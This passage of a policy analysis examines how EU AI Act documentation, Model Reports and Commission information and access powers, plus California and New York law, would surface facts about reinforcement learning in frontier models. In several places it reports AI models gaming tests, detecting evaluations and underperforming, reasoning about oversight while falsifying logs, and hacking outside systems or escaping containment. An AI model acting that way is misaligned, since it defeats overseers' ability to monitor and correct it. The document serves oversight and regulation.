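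Much of Model A's RL fits neither description. Its coding rollouts came from the model itself, whereas the section on synthetic data concerns training on the outputs of *another* model. A test program scored the rollouts, so the only human or AI feedback came from the monitor. The developer should probably mention the tasks in the catch-all section on other sources, or under private datasets if it bought them from a supplier, but a sentence or two would be enough. The Commission designed the summary mainly to help copyright holders and others exercise their legal rights, and deliberately left out the exact mix of data and the precise way developers train their models. Developers report sizes in three very broad ranges and may exclude "dynamic datasets", which describes rollouts rather well. Models A and B would both fall under "more than 10 trillion tokens" with or without their RL.

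Two recent summaries show how little information this can produce about reinforcement learning (RL). Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content Claude Opus 5* (2026) lists "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning" among the types of text and images, but does not mention environments or graders. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) does not mention RL. It says that experienced professionals helped create data representing real knowledge work, but that data could be RL tasks or worked examples for the model to imitate.

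Developers have also been slow to provide things the template does spell out. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker run by the Irish research group AIAL, lists 80 summaries and another 46 models that appear to need one but don't have one. It grades summaries using the method in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). The GPT-6 Astra summary gets C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, and the Claude Opus 5 summary gets C and D+. The best grades go mostly to smaller European projects, such as Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative. AIAL reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled, although the template requires a list. The AI Office is investigating compliance, according to press coverage that AIAL cites. Better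 enforcement would presumably get the list of websites published, but it would do much less for disclosure about RL because the template asks so little about it.

### Openly released models

Developers don't have to keep the technical documentation for a model if they release it under a free and open-source licence and make its parameters, architecture and usage information public. This exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so Model A's developer would have to keep the documentation even if it released the model on those terms.

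Under the Commission's guidelines, a model does not qualify for the exemption if its licence allows only research or non-commercial use, or requires extra permission once a product has a certain number of users. It also does not qualify if the developer charges for access or hosts it only on a site that shows advertisements. Exempt developers must still have a copyright policy and publish the training summary.

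Open models are only partly transparent about RL, although their transparency is part of the reason for the exemption. Anyone can download the parameters and test how the model behaves, which is an advantage over a closed model. But the parameters don't reveal which tasks were used in RL or how a grader scored them, and the developer can qualify for the exemption without publishing any information about training. An open model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, half of it for RL, could therefore be exempt despite using more than five times as much RL compute as Model B.

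The documentation would isolate RL in one unusual case. A company that becomes a provider by modifying someone else's model has to document only the modification. If a second company did all of Model A's RL and passed the one-third test, its documentation would cover only RL, and its compute entry would presumably be the RL figure. A single company that did all the training would instead record one compute total that includes RL.

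### Developers who have not signed the Code

According to a European Commission Q&A, the Code creates no obligations of its own. Developers that don't sign it, have the same duties under Article 53 and Annex XI, but they do not have to use the Code's form, with its boxes, precision requirements and recommended lengths. PPC Land reported in July 2025 that Meta would not sign.

Developers that do not adhere to the Code of Practice must show that they comply by other adequate means. They must report their measures to the AI Office, and the Commission suggests comparing those measures with the Code's to identify gaps. It also warns that these developers may receive more requests for information, because the AI Office will know less about how they work. For RL, the difference between developers that adhere to the Code and those that do not may be small. Neither group has to break down its compute.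 A developer working directly from the Annex at least starts from the words "detailed description" and has no sample answer to copy.

### How far the documentation answers the five questions

Suppose a developer writes the shortest documentation that would probably comply, using the form, and the AI Office obtains all of it:

| Question | Would the documentation answer it? |
|---|---|
| 1. Total training compute | Yes, to two significant figures. |
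| 2. Compute spent on RL | No, unless the developer volunteers it. |
| 3. Kinds and lengths of RL tasks | The kinds in outline, but not the lengths. |
| 4. What was rewarded and how it was graded | In outline. The developer should identify the main sources of reward, but could leave out the scoring rules and penalties. |
| 5. Whether the written reasoning was rewarded or penalised | Probably not. It could count as a key design choice, but the developer decides whether to treat it as one. |

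The AI Office has the most room to get better answers on question 4, because the Annex already covers what the model is designed to optimise for and the only dispute is over how much detail to give. On question 2, it would be asking for a figure that the Annex does not specifically mention.

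## European Union: the safety reports a developer must send

Developers keep the technical documentation until an official asks for it. Those that sign the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* also promise to send the AI Office a safety report, called a Model Report, for each model with systemic risk that they release, without waiting for a request. The Code's Safety and Security chapter, drafted by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets the rules for the report. The report is the main way an EU regulator automatically receives a description of training methods. Signatories must send it unredacted, except where a national security law requires redactions.

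### What arrives, and when

Suppose the developer of Model A, the invented model with an RL share of 25 percent, has signed the Code. The AI Office would receive information in this order:

1. **The notification** that the model meets or will meet the 10^25 FLOP threshold, which the AI Act itself requires.
2. **The Safety and Security Framework**, a company-wide document on how the developer assesses and reduces systemic risk. The developer must approve it within four weeks of the notification and at least two weeks before release, then give the AI Office access within five business days.
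3. **The Model Report**, by the time the developer places the model on the EU market.
4. **Updated Model Reports**, within five business days of the developer approving each one.

The developer can send the Model Report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith. It must then send an interim report without delay, explaining why it considers the risks acceptable and describing anything that materially changes the wider risk picture. The interim report doesn't have to describe how the developer trained the model, so the AI Office might not have that information for the first three weeks after release.

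The Framework covers a company's models in general, so it is unlikely to detail a particular training run, but its testing rules could offer a clue. Signatories must run lighter tests throughout a model's development and explain in the Framework what triggers them. The chapter suggests training compute and development stages as possible triggers. A developer that tested its model every time RL compute doubled would have to include that rule, but one that tested every three months would not have to mention RL.

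### The items that touch on training

Measure 7.1 requires "a high-level description" of the model and how the developer built it, "including its training method and data", and of how these differ from the developer's other models on the market. Under the chapter's glossary, "including" introduces the minimum, so a signatory can't leave out the training method. But it can be brief. If Model A's developer had already released Model B, with an RL share of 2.5 percent, it might write:

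> We pretrained Model A in much the same way as Model B, on somewhat less text. We then used considerably more reinforcement learning, mostly on software tasks.

The AI Office would learn from this that RL had grown, but not that it had grown tenfold. A less forthcoming developer might leave out the second sentence, arguing that it had changed only the amount of RL, not the method. That argument seems weak, because the extra RL is the main difference between how the two models were developed.

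Signatories must also describe how they use the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. For example, if Model A graded rollouts for its successor, the developer should say so in Model A's report.

Measure 7.3 requires a description of all safety mitigations and their limitations, and here the description is not qualified as "high-level". The chapter treats training a model to refuse certain requests as a safety mitigation, so the description must cover RL for safety but not RL that only makes a model better at coding. Its example of a limitation is that training on examples of bad behaviour can make later instances harder to identify. Penalising a model for mentioning cheating in its written reasoning can cause a similar problem, so the natural reading is that a developer that relies on that reasoning as a safeguard must report any such penalty.

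Under the same measure, signatories also give a high-level description of the techniques and assets they plan to use to develop the model over the next six months, and of how later models may differ in capabilities and propensities (what a model can do and what it tends to do). This would include a plan to move from day-long to month-long RL tasks. The chapter allows for changes to such plans, so the developer would not be bound by them.

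Under Measure 7.5, the report must include information that helps the AI Office understand whether the model materially changes "the systemic risk landscape". The chapter gives four examples:

- scaling laws that suggest novel ways of improving capabilities
- new architectures that make models materially more capable or efficient
- information about whether mitigations work, such as written reasoning that has become harder for people to read
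- techniques that make it materially easier to spread training across separate sites

A scaling law is a systematic relationship between performance and something like model size or compute. If a developer found that coding ability rose predictably with RL compute, it would have a scaling law for RL. Whether that suggests a *novel* way of improving capabilities is debatable, since researchers were already publishing studies of RL scaling in 2025. The list only gives examples, so a developer can't ignore a material change because it isn't listed, and it doesn't have to report a listed item that changes nothing material. Because the developer makes that judgement first, the AI Office may never learn what it left out.

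### Updates after more training

Measure 7.6 covers RL that continues after a model's release. Signatories must update the Model Report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their case for the model's safety, such as "further post-training" that materially changes the model's capabilities or propensities. A developer that plans to release the changed model must finish the new risk assessment and the update first.

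Signatories must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip an update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances (such as the tools it can use) have not changed, if a more capable model will replace it within a month, or if it qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" for every risk they have identified. Each update includes a changelog and revised versions of the items on training. If a developer's reports mention RL, successive updates could show the AI Office how the developer's use of it was changing.

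### Samples of what the model did

Most of a Model Report is the developer's own account. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, objects that the most demanding duties rest on such self-declarations and calls for the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute use and test results.

For each relevant evaluation, the chapter requires signatories to give the AI Office at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. These could reveal habits that the model picked up in RL, such as looking for ways around a test, but five samples would usually miss an uncommon habit. In OpenAI's test on falsifying safety logs, the released o3 model reasoned about grading or oversight in 2.7 percent of attempts. At that rate, five random attempts would have about a 13 percent chance of including at least one case, and a hundred would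 have about a 94 percent chance. The AI Office can ask for more samples, but the chapter does not specify that samples must include the model's written reasoning.

### Loss of control as a required topic

The chapter names four systemic risks that signatories must assess for every model it covers: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Because loss of control is on the list, signatories can't decide that scheming is too speculative to discuss. The Commission included all four risks in a statement on its new enforcement powers that Fortune (2026) quoted in July.

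Loss of control means people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The chapter lists misalignment with human intent, deception, resistance to goal modification and power-seeking among the possible sources. Its definition of deception covers a model that detects a test and deliberately underperforms, which is very close to what researchers mean by scheming.

For each of these risks, signatories must write scenarios, test the model, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. The Model Report must then contain "a detailed justification" for considering the risks acceptable.

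### Can a developer justify its risk estimate without describing RL?

The case for a duty to report facts about RL starts from that justification. To judge the risk of losing control of a model, a developer must consider whether the model might deceive the people overseeing it. Good behaviour in tests is weak evidence that it would not, as the model that Mitrani Hadida and colleagues trained illustrates. A justification that omits how the developer trained the model, and in particular what earned the model reward, is therefore incomplete, and the AI Office could reject it as insufficiently detailed.

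Some of the chapter's wording supports this argument. Signatories must report the results of their risk analysis and "any information relevant to understanding them". If tests showed a model tampering with its own checks, its reward in coding tasks would surely be relevant to understanding why. The chapter also includes an instruction to interpret it in light of its purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risk.

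Chan (2026), in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, applies that kind of reading to the model specification, a document setting out how the developer intends the model to behave. Signatories must include one, but the chapter does not fix how detailed it should be. Chan argues that the specification exists to help the AI Office judge whether the developer's mitigations are appropriate, so it must include every detail that could significantly affect systemic risk. For instance, a rule against helping people obtain nuclear weapons should make clear whether the model may still give general facts about them. By the same logic, the description of training would have to include any facts about RL that significantly affect the risk of losing control.

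That logic is harder to apply to training, because the chapter asks only for a "high-level" description. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets another part of the chapter by its ordinary meaning, the surrounding text and its purpose. For "high-level", the first two favour the developer. The ordinary meaning is an outline. In the surrounding text, the chapter requires a high-level description of the model's architecture in the Model Report and a detailed one on file for the AI Office to request. It doesn't require a detailed description of the training method, so the drafters probably did not intend one. Purpose favours the AI Office, but it doesn't easily justify reading "high-level" as a demand for scoring rules.

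The risk justification is a better basis because it must be detailed. But a developer may be able to write one without relying on training. Under the chapter, signatories assess the four named risks using tiers they define by a model's capabilities, and considering its propensities is optional. A developer can therefore argue that its model is not yet capable of escaping human control, whatever propensities it may have learned. If the tests support that claim, the RL facts add little to the justification.

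This argument becomes less convincing as models improve. Once a model could plausibly evade control, the developer has to argue either that it wouldn't try or that safeguards would stop it. Some of those arguments depend on facts about RL. If a developer used Rohin Shah's reasoning that training on week-long tasks gives a model little reason to pursue long-term power, it would have to state how long its tasks were. If it relied on reading the model's reasoning, it would have to explain whether training had affected that reasoning. But the developer chooses its argument, and few plausible arguments would require an exact figure for RL compute. So the case for a duty holds only where the developer's own argument depends on RL, or where test results are hard to interpret without information about RL.

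### The missing file on model adaptations

The Code leaves Annex XI's item on model adaptations to the Safety and Security chapter. Measure 10.1 of that chapter lists four detailed descriptions that signatories must keep for the AI Office: the architecture, how the model fits into larger systems, the evaluations and the safety mitigations. Adaptations are not on the list. Training to make a model safer falls under mitigations, but no item is dedicated to training that makes it more capable.

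A signatory could therefore follow the chapter closely without ever writing a detailed account of the RL that made its model good at coding. The drafters seem to have preferred the narrow reading of the Annex, under which it covers only safety work. The AI Office does not have to accept that reading, but to get the account it would have to ask for more than its own approved method of compliance requires.

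The same measure requires signatories to keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments, and they must also describe in the Model Report how they decided to release the model. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that nobody compels developers to disclose choices such as what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. Given these requirements, that seems too strong for signatories. The criticism is fairer when applied to reward design, because the chapter has no item on why a developer rewarded one behaviour and not another, and the documentation form covers such choices only in outline.

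### Models that count as similarly safe or safer

The chapter lightens some duties for a model that is no riskier than one already assessed. For each risk, the developer compares the new model with a "safe reference model" and must show three things:

- It foresees no materially different way for the risk to arise.
- The new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor differences that do not materially increase the risk.
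- It knows of no difference between the models that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and has no other reason to suspect an increase.

The developer then does not need outside evaluators for that risk, but it must still submit a Model Report, including the description of training and a justification for the comparison.

A developer could build a smaller model with less pretraining than Model B but much more RL, and get the same benchmark scores. If the benchmarks measure only skills, they won't show whether the model has become more inclined to seek reward. The third condition should catch this, but its examples of characteristics include propensities and safety mitigations, not training methods. The developer could cite researchers' disagreement about whether RL leads to scheming, but that would be a weak defence. Both sides expect RL to produce models that pursue reward, and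 the chapter calls for a wide safety margin when information is lacking.

The reference model may itself be poorly documented, because a model released before the chapter's publication in July 2025 can serve as a reference even if the AI Office has never received a Model Report on it. The European Commission has given developers of models released before 2 August 2025 until August 2027 to comply with the Act.

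### What the public can see

Signatories must publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risk. They can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would undermine their safeguards. The summary of a Model Report must include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and the mitigations, but it doesn't have to describe training. Signatories don't have to publish a summary for a model that counts as similarly safe or safer. A developer could therefore give the AI Office a candid account of its reinforcement learning without publishing any of it.

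### Models used only inside the company

A developer has to send a Model Report only if it releases the model. A developer that trains a model with a lot of RL and uses it only to write code for its own staff never has to send one. The developer still promises to assess the risks throughout development and to continue only if they are acceptable, but the AI Office would not automatically see the assessment.

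The AI Office would get some information in other ways. The Framework must take account of models the company is developing or using, and the report on a released model must describe any versions of it in use, which would seem to include internal ones. A developer that continued RL on a released model and kept the result in-house should therefore describe it as a version, but would not have to if it started afresh and called the result a new model.

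Developers must report serious incidents that occur at any point in a model's life, including before release. The initial report is due within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The final report, due within 60 days of the developer resolving the incident, must analyse the root cause and the factors that contributed to the model's outputs. If an investigation found that a model broke into a system because reinforcement learning had rewarded it for getting past obstacles, that finding would belong in the final report.

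OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the Commission after their models hacked outside systems, as Foo (2026) reported in July. According to Uuk, the Commission has since asked both companies for more details, including about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The chapter lists less legible reasoning as an example of what a Model Report might contain, so the information the Commission had already received was apparently not enough.

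### Who has signed

Kroet (2025) reported in August 2025 that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the code of practice. By September 2026, the European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies, plus xAI as a partial signatory.

| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed the Code | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral AI, IBM, Cohere, ServiceNow, WRITER, Pleias, LINAGORA, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, Open Hippo, AI Studio Delta |
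| Signed only the Safety and Security chapter | xAI |
| Refused | Meta |
| Not on the list | Other developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot |

The AI Office can expect fewer Model Reports than there are signatories, because the chapter is relevant only to the few companies with models that pose systemic risk. xAI has promised to send Model Reports but must show in some other way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta and the Chinese developers not listed as signatories have not promised to send them, although the Act's duties still apply to any of their models on the EU market.

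Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Until August 2026, the AI Office also treated signatories that had not yet fully implemented the code as acting in good faith, so early Model Reports may be less complete.

Signatories can also help shape how the AI Office applies the chapter, through a taskforce that the Office chairs. The taskforce discussed safety measures on 17 July 2026, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. It would be an obvious place to agree that a "high-level description" of training should include the RL share. The AI Office must review the Code at least every two years, so it could propose adding the RL share to the text.

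### What the Model Report would tell the AI Office

| Question | Shortest report that would probably comply | When the AI Office could expect more |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Total training compute | No figure. | It already has the total from the notification. |
| 2. Compute spent on RL | No figure, but some indication if RL has grown sharply since earlier models. | If the growth materially changes the risk picture, though even then a figure is not guaranteed. |
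| 3. Kinds and lengths of RL tasks | Perhaps the main kinds, but not the lengths. | If the developer's case for safety depends on the tasks being short or narrow. |
| 4. What was rewarded and how it was graded | Safety training and its limitations, plus the behaviour the developer intended. Little about rewards for capability. | If the rewards help explain worrying test results. |
| 5. Whether the written reasoning was rewarded or penalised | Yes, if the developer relies on reading it as a safeguard and training has made that less reliable. Otherwise probably not. | If the reasoning has become harder to read. |

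The model specification is a poor substitute for a full answer to question 4. A specification might state that the model should never tamper with tests even though the model's coding tasks rewarded any solution that passed them. An official who had only the specification could not detect this mismatch.

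## European Union: what the Commission can demand

A developer can keep adequate technical documentation and send an adequate Model Report without saying how much RL a model received, how long the training tasks were or exactly what was rewarded. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand those facts through the AI Office and fine a developer that withholds them. An official would normally talk to the developer first, then send a formal request, then seek access to the model if the answers were inadequate. Orders to change or withdraw a model come later, along with most fines.

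### Talking first

On the European Commission's guidance page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office calls technical compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice". It has held these talks with developers since August 2025 to check how they assess and reduce systemic risks, and it planned to continue or intensify them once its formal powers began.

A dialogue would be a good way for the AI Office to find out what records of RL a developer keeps before deciding what to request formally. The Office could ask whether the developer measures RL in chip-hours or FLOP, and whether it stores its rollouts. The developer may give vague answers, but the Office can then use its formal powers.

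### Requesting documents and information

Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can request the documentation that the developer has to draw up anyway, and "any additional information that is necessary" for assessing whether the developer complies with the Act. The second power matters more for RL because it isn't limited to existing documents. A developer that has never calculated its RL share could therefore have to work it out from its records.

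The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The developer must reply. Its lawyers can answer on its behalf, but the developer remains responsible for what they say.

If a company doesn't answer the Commission's first request, the Commission can send a second, and the company then risks a fine for not responding, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. A company that gives a misleading answer seems to risk a fine from the first request, since even that request must include the warning about fines.

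### Getting access to the model

Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that the Commission can do this when the information it has gathered is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, for example after an alert from its scientific panel.

The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August. The Commission must adopt a decision that specifies the technical means, components, conditions and time limit for access. It can also set a minimum speed and capacity, so a developer can't frustrate an evaluation by offering a very slow connection. The access may include:

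- programming interfaces and internal access
- source code
- model weights (the trained parameters)
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while someone interacts with the model

The access the Commission demands may also include "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider", and the list is not exhaustive. The Commission can require the developer to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. Otherwise, the developer could read the test questions in the logs and train its next model on them.

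A Model Report must contain five random samples per evaluation. With these powers, evaluators could run a test thousands of times, with and without signs of monitoring, and compare the results. Employee-level access would presumably also show them the model's full written reasoning, of which the public product shows only a summary.

### Does access extend to the training materials?

An evaluator trying to find out what a model was rewarded for would look for the code that scored rollouts, the training environments and the training logs. The Implementing Regulation doesn't name any of these.

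Some of its wording suggests that access covers only the finished model. The relevant article is about access to "general-purpose AI models", and it requires developers to provide access to all the necessary elements *of the model*. A scoring program is not an element of the model in the ordinary sense, since the developer could delete it without changing how the model works. The infrastructure on the list is the kind used for hosting, not training.

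Other wording supports broader access. "Source code" has no such restriction, and because a model's weights are numbers, much of the interesting source code is the code that trained it. Some employees can open the scoring code and search the logs, so "all levels of access granted to employees" could include those permissions, although a developer would reply that the phrase means access to the model. The Regulation also ties access to the purpose of the evaluation, so the scoring code is hard to dismiss as irrelevant if officials are investigating whether a model learned to cheat on its tests.

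The Commission can avoid much of this argument by using Article 91 for the training materials and Article 92 for the model:

| Material | Through an information request | Through access to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights | Unnecessary, because Article 92 is the better route | Yes, named in the Regulation |
| Scoring code | Yes, if necessary to assess compliance | Probably, as source code |
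| Training logs and stored rollouts | Yes, on the same condition | Doubtful, because they are records about the model |
| RL environments | A description, and probably a copy | Arguable, if evaluators need them to test the model |
| Snapshots from before and during RL | A list of those that exist | Arguable, as earlier versions of the same model |

Snapshots would be especially valuable because evaluators could compare the model before and after RL, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3. The Commission has some basis for requesting them. It told Tech Policy Press that a developer's duties to assess and mitigate systemic risk run from the start of the large pretraining run until the model is retired (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). On that view, a snapshot from the middle of RL is an early stage of the regulated model.

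The Commission can obtain only what still exists. Annex XI requires developers to describe training, but does not list snapshots, rollouts or scoring code among the things they must keep. A developer that routinely deletes them could truthfully say it no longer has them.

### Orders and fines

Article 93 allows the Commission to require a developer to comply with its obligations, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The first power could be useful for RL. If the AI Office decided that the minimal description of Model A's training did not meet Annex XI, it could order the developer to write a better one.

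The Commission can also make a developer's own promises legally binding. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, where companies often end an investigation by offering to change their conduct. The promises have to address a systemic risk, so an offer to stop penalising written reasoning would qualify more easily than an offer only to report RL compute every year.

In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. To do so, it needs initial evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

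The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts 3 percent at more than €9 billion. Article 101 sets the same maximum for withholding information or access as for breaking the Act's other rules on general-purpose models. Christoph mistakenly gives a lower maximum of 1 percent or €7.5 million for withholding information or access.

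Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. It has five years from the conduct to impose the fine. Each request for information restarts this period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time spent in court. A developer that gave a misleading answer about reinforcement learning in December 2026 could therefore face a fine as late as December 2036.

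### A request that would answer questions 2 to 5

This invented request concerns Model A, whose RL share is 25 percent:

> **Legal basis:** Article 91(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689.
>
> **Purpose:** To check whether you have documented Model A's training as Article 53 and Annex XI require, and assessed and mitigated the risk of loss of control as Article 55 requires.
>
> **Information required,** for all reinforcement learning that contributed to Model A:
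>
> 1. State the compute used, in FLOP and chip-hours, separately for generating rollouts, updating the model and running graders. Include discarded rollouts, and give a margin of error for each figure.
> 2. List the kinds of task. For each, give the number of rollouts, their median and maximum length in tokens and hours, and the tools available to the model.
> 3. For each kind of task, explain everything that raised or lowered the score, and who or what decided it. Provide the scoring code, the instructions to graders, and 100 randomly chosen rollouts with their scores. Describe any ways you know of that the model scored well without doing the task.
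> 4. State whether the model's written reasoning ever affected a score or the choice of rollouts to train on, even by accident.
>
> **Deadline:** 20 working days.
>
> **Fines:** Under Article 101, you can be fined up to 3 percent of your worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

The items correspond to questions 2 to 5 in order. The first specifies both units because the RL share can be twice as large in chip-hours as in FLOP. The fourth covers the choice of rollouts because a developer can discourage a kind of reasoning without penalizing it, by discarding the rollouts that contain it.

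The random rollouts in item 3 provide a limited check on the developer's description. If Model A used a trick in one in a thousand of its 10^8 software rollouts, it would have used the trick 100,000 times, but a sample of 100 rollouts would have only about a 10 percent chance of including an example. To find something that rare, officials would have to search the stored rollouts or make the developer search them.

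### How far the request can go

**Purpose and necessity.** Items 1 and 2 are fairly easy to justify because Annex XI already covers computational resources and training techniques. Item 4 is easy to justify if the developer relies on reading the model's reasoning to keep it safe, and harder otherwise. A dispute is most likely over the scoring code. A developer could argue that a written explanation is enough to assess compliance. The AI Office might do better to ask for the explanation first, and for the code only if the explanation doesn't match the rollouts.

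The Commission's purpose must be to check this developer's compliance, so it could not request the information just to learn whether RL is growing across the industry. But the Act also allows requests on behalf of the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts. If the panel makes a well-supported request, the Commission can ask developers for information the panel needs for its tasks, provided the request is proportionate. Those tasks include alerting the AI Office to systemic risks and advising on how to evaluate models, so the panel could make a reasonable case for asking every large developer for its RL share.

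The Act exempts research before a model goes on the market, but lawyers disagree about how far the exemption reaches. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on how the Commission's powers apply to models still in testing, because the Act is product legislation. The exemption probably wouldn't help Model A's developer, since the Act explicitly requires documentation of how a released model was trained. It could help a company that does a lot of RL on a model and uses it only internally.

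**Confidentiality.** The protection for trade secrets in the technical documentation applies here too. Outside experts who evaluate a model must also commit to confidentiality and maintain security protocols. A developer's answers could be exposed if the Commission relies on them in a case against another developer. The accused company's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the whole unredacted file, but may not share its contents with the company. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document from them too.

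**Misleading answers.** The threat of a fine for misleading answers works best when the question is precise. If the AI Office only asks Model A's developer to "describe the training method", the developer could defend an answer as vague as its minimal entry. If the Office asks whether written reasoning ever affected a score, a "no" would be false, because the developer penalized the model for reasoning in the wrong language.

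Officials would still have to discover the falsehood. They could compare the answer with the scoring code, or an employee could report it through the AI Office's whistleblower tool, described in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The Commission could reopen any proceedings it had closed on the basis of misleading information.

### What the AI Office has asked for so far

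In August 2026, the AI Office sent some of its first formal requests to developers of the most advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that these covered protection against model theft, access for outside evaluators, and how companies handle outside safety recommendations and monitor use after release. Not every developer received one, because the AI Office was already in close dialogue with some. More than 30 companies received requests about copyright.

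Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic followed in October, after their models broke into outside organisations' systems during tests. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The Commission asked about every case in which a model had escaped containment, whether these cases affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and safety practices. Members of the scientific panel contributed questions, as the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports.

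*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or January. As of 6 December, the Commission said it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

None of the publicly known questions is about RL compute, task lengths or rewards. The closest is one Uuk reported, about whether new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. A good answer might have to explain whether training had affected the models' written reasoning, but a developer could answer by describing only what its monitors can and can't detect.

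### Staff and expertise

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. Christoph considers the Office significantly under-resourced and cites a report by the policy group Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act for the European Parliament, told Soares that the legal powers are sufficient but the Office needs political backing, resources and technical expertise.

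Besides the scientific panel, the Commission has appointed a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who works on the safety and verification of AI systems. It can also hire outside evaluators, although Christoph describes the pool of qualified people as small. The independence rules could shrink that pool further, because the Commission must consider any contracts an expert has had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months, and many of the people who know most about frontier models have worked with the companies that make them.

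A team of this size would struggle to read RL records in full. Model A's software rollouts alone come to 6 × 10^12 tokens, so officials would have to rely on samples, automated searches or the developer's own summaries.

### Knowing what to ask

For a released model with systemic risk, the Commission can probably obtain any fact about RL that it knows to ask for, if the developer still has the records. One could reasonably conclude that the EU needs only better questions, not a new reporting rule. The sample request partly supports that conclusion, because it requires no inside knowledge of Model A and the AI Office could send much the same text to every developer of a model with systemic risk.

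Officials have to suspect something before they can ask about it. The October requests followed incidents that the companies had disclosed. When a company doesn't disclose an incident, the AI Office may have little basis for a request. Soares reports that OpenAI failed to submit a required report about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public software repository. The AI Office can't solve this problem by asking for "everything relevant about RL", because a request must specify the information required.

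This reply is weaker for RL compute and task lengths, which officials can request in the same words every time, and much stronger for unusual features of reward design. Crucially, every scored rollout in the experiment by Mitrani Hadida and colleagues contained signs of monitoring. The sample request doesn't cover this, and a developer could answer all four items truthfully without mentioning it. The 100 random rollouts would contain the evidence, but someone at the AI Office would have to read them closely enough to notice the pattern.

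## California and New York: published reports, risk summaries and incident reports

The European Commission can demand information about reinforcement learning once it knows to ask. California and New York rely far more on what developers publish or send without being asked, and neither state's law requires developers to describe how they trained a model.

The two laws have almost the same text. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, a few months before California enacted SB 53. On 27 March 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment that brought New York's law much closer to California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's alert. The amendment replaced the original text with one that follows SB 53 clause by clause in most places.

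Both laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so the hypothetical Model A, at 3.2 × 10^25, is not covered. Suppose its developer then trains Model C with ten times the compute and the same 25 percent RL share, for a total of 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP, including 8 × 10^25 for RL. Also suppose the developer has annual revenue above $500 million, so it is a large frontier developer with the full set of duties.

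### What a transparency report must contain

A developer must publish a transparency report on its website when it releases a frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. The required contents are the same in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, and in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*:

- the developer's website
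- a way for people to contact the developer
- the release date
- the languages the model supports
- the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images
- its intended uses
- any general restrictions or conditions on its use

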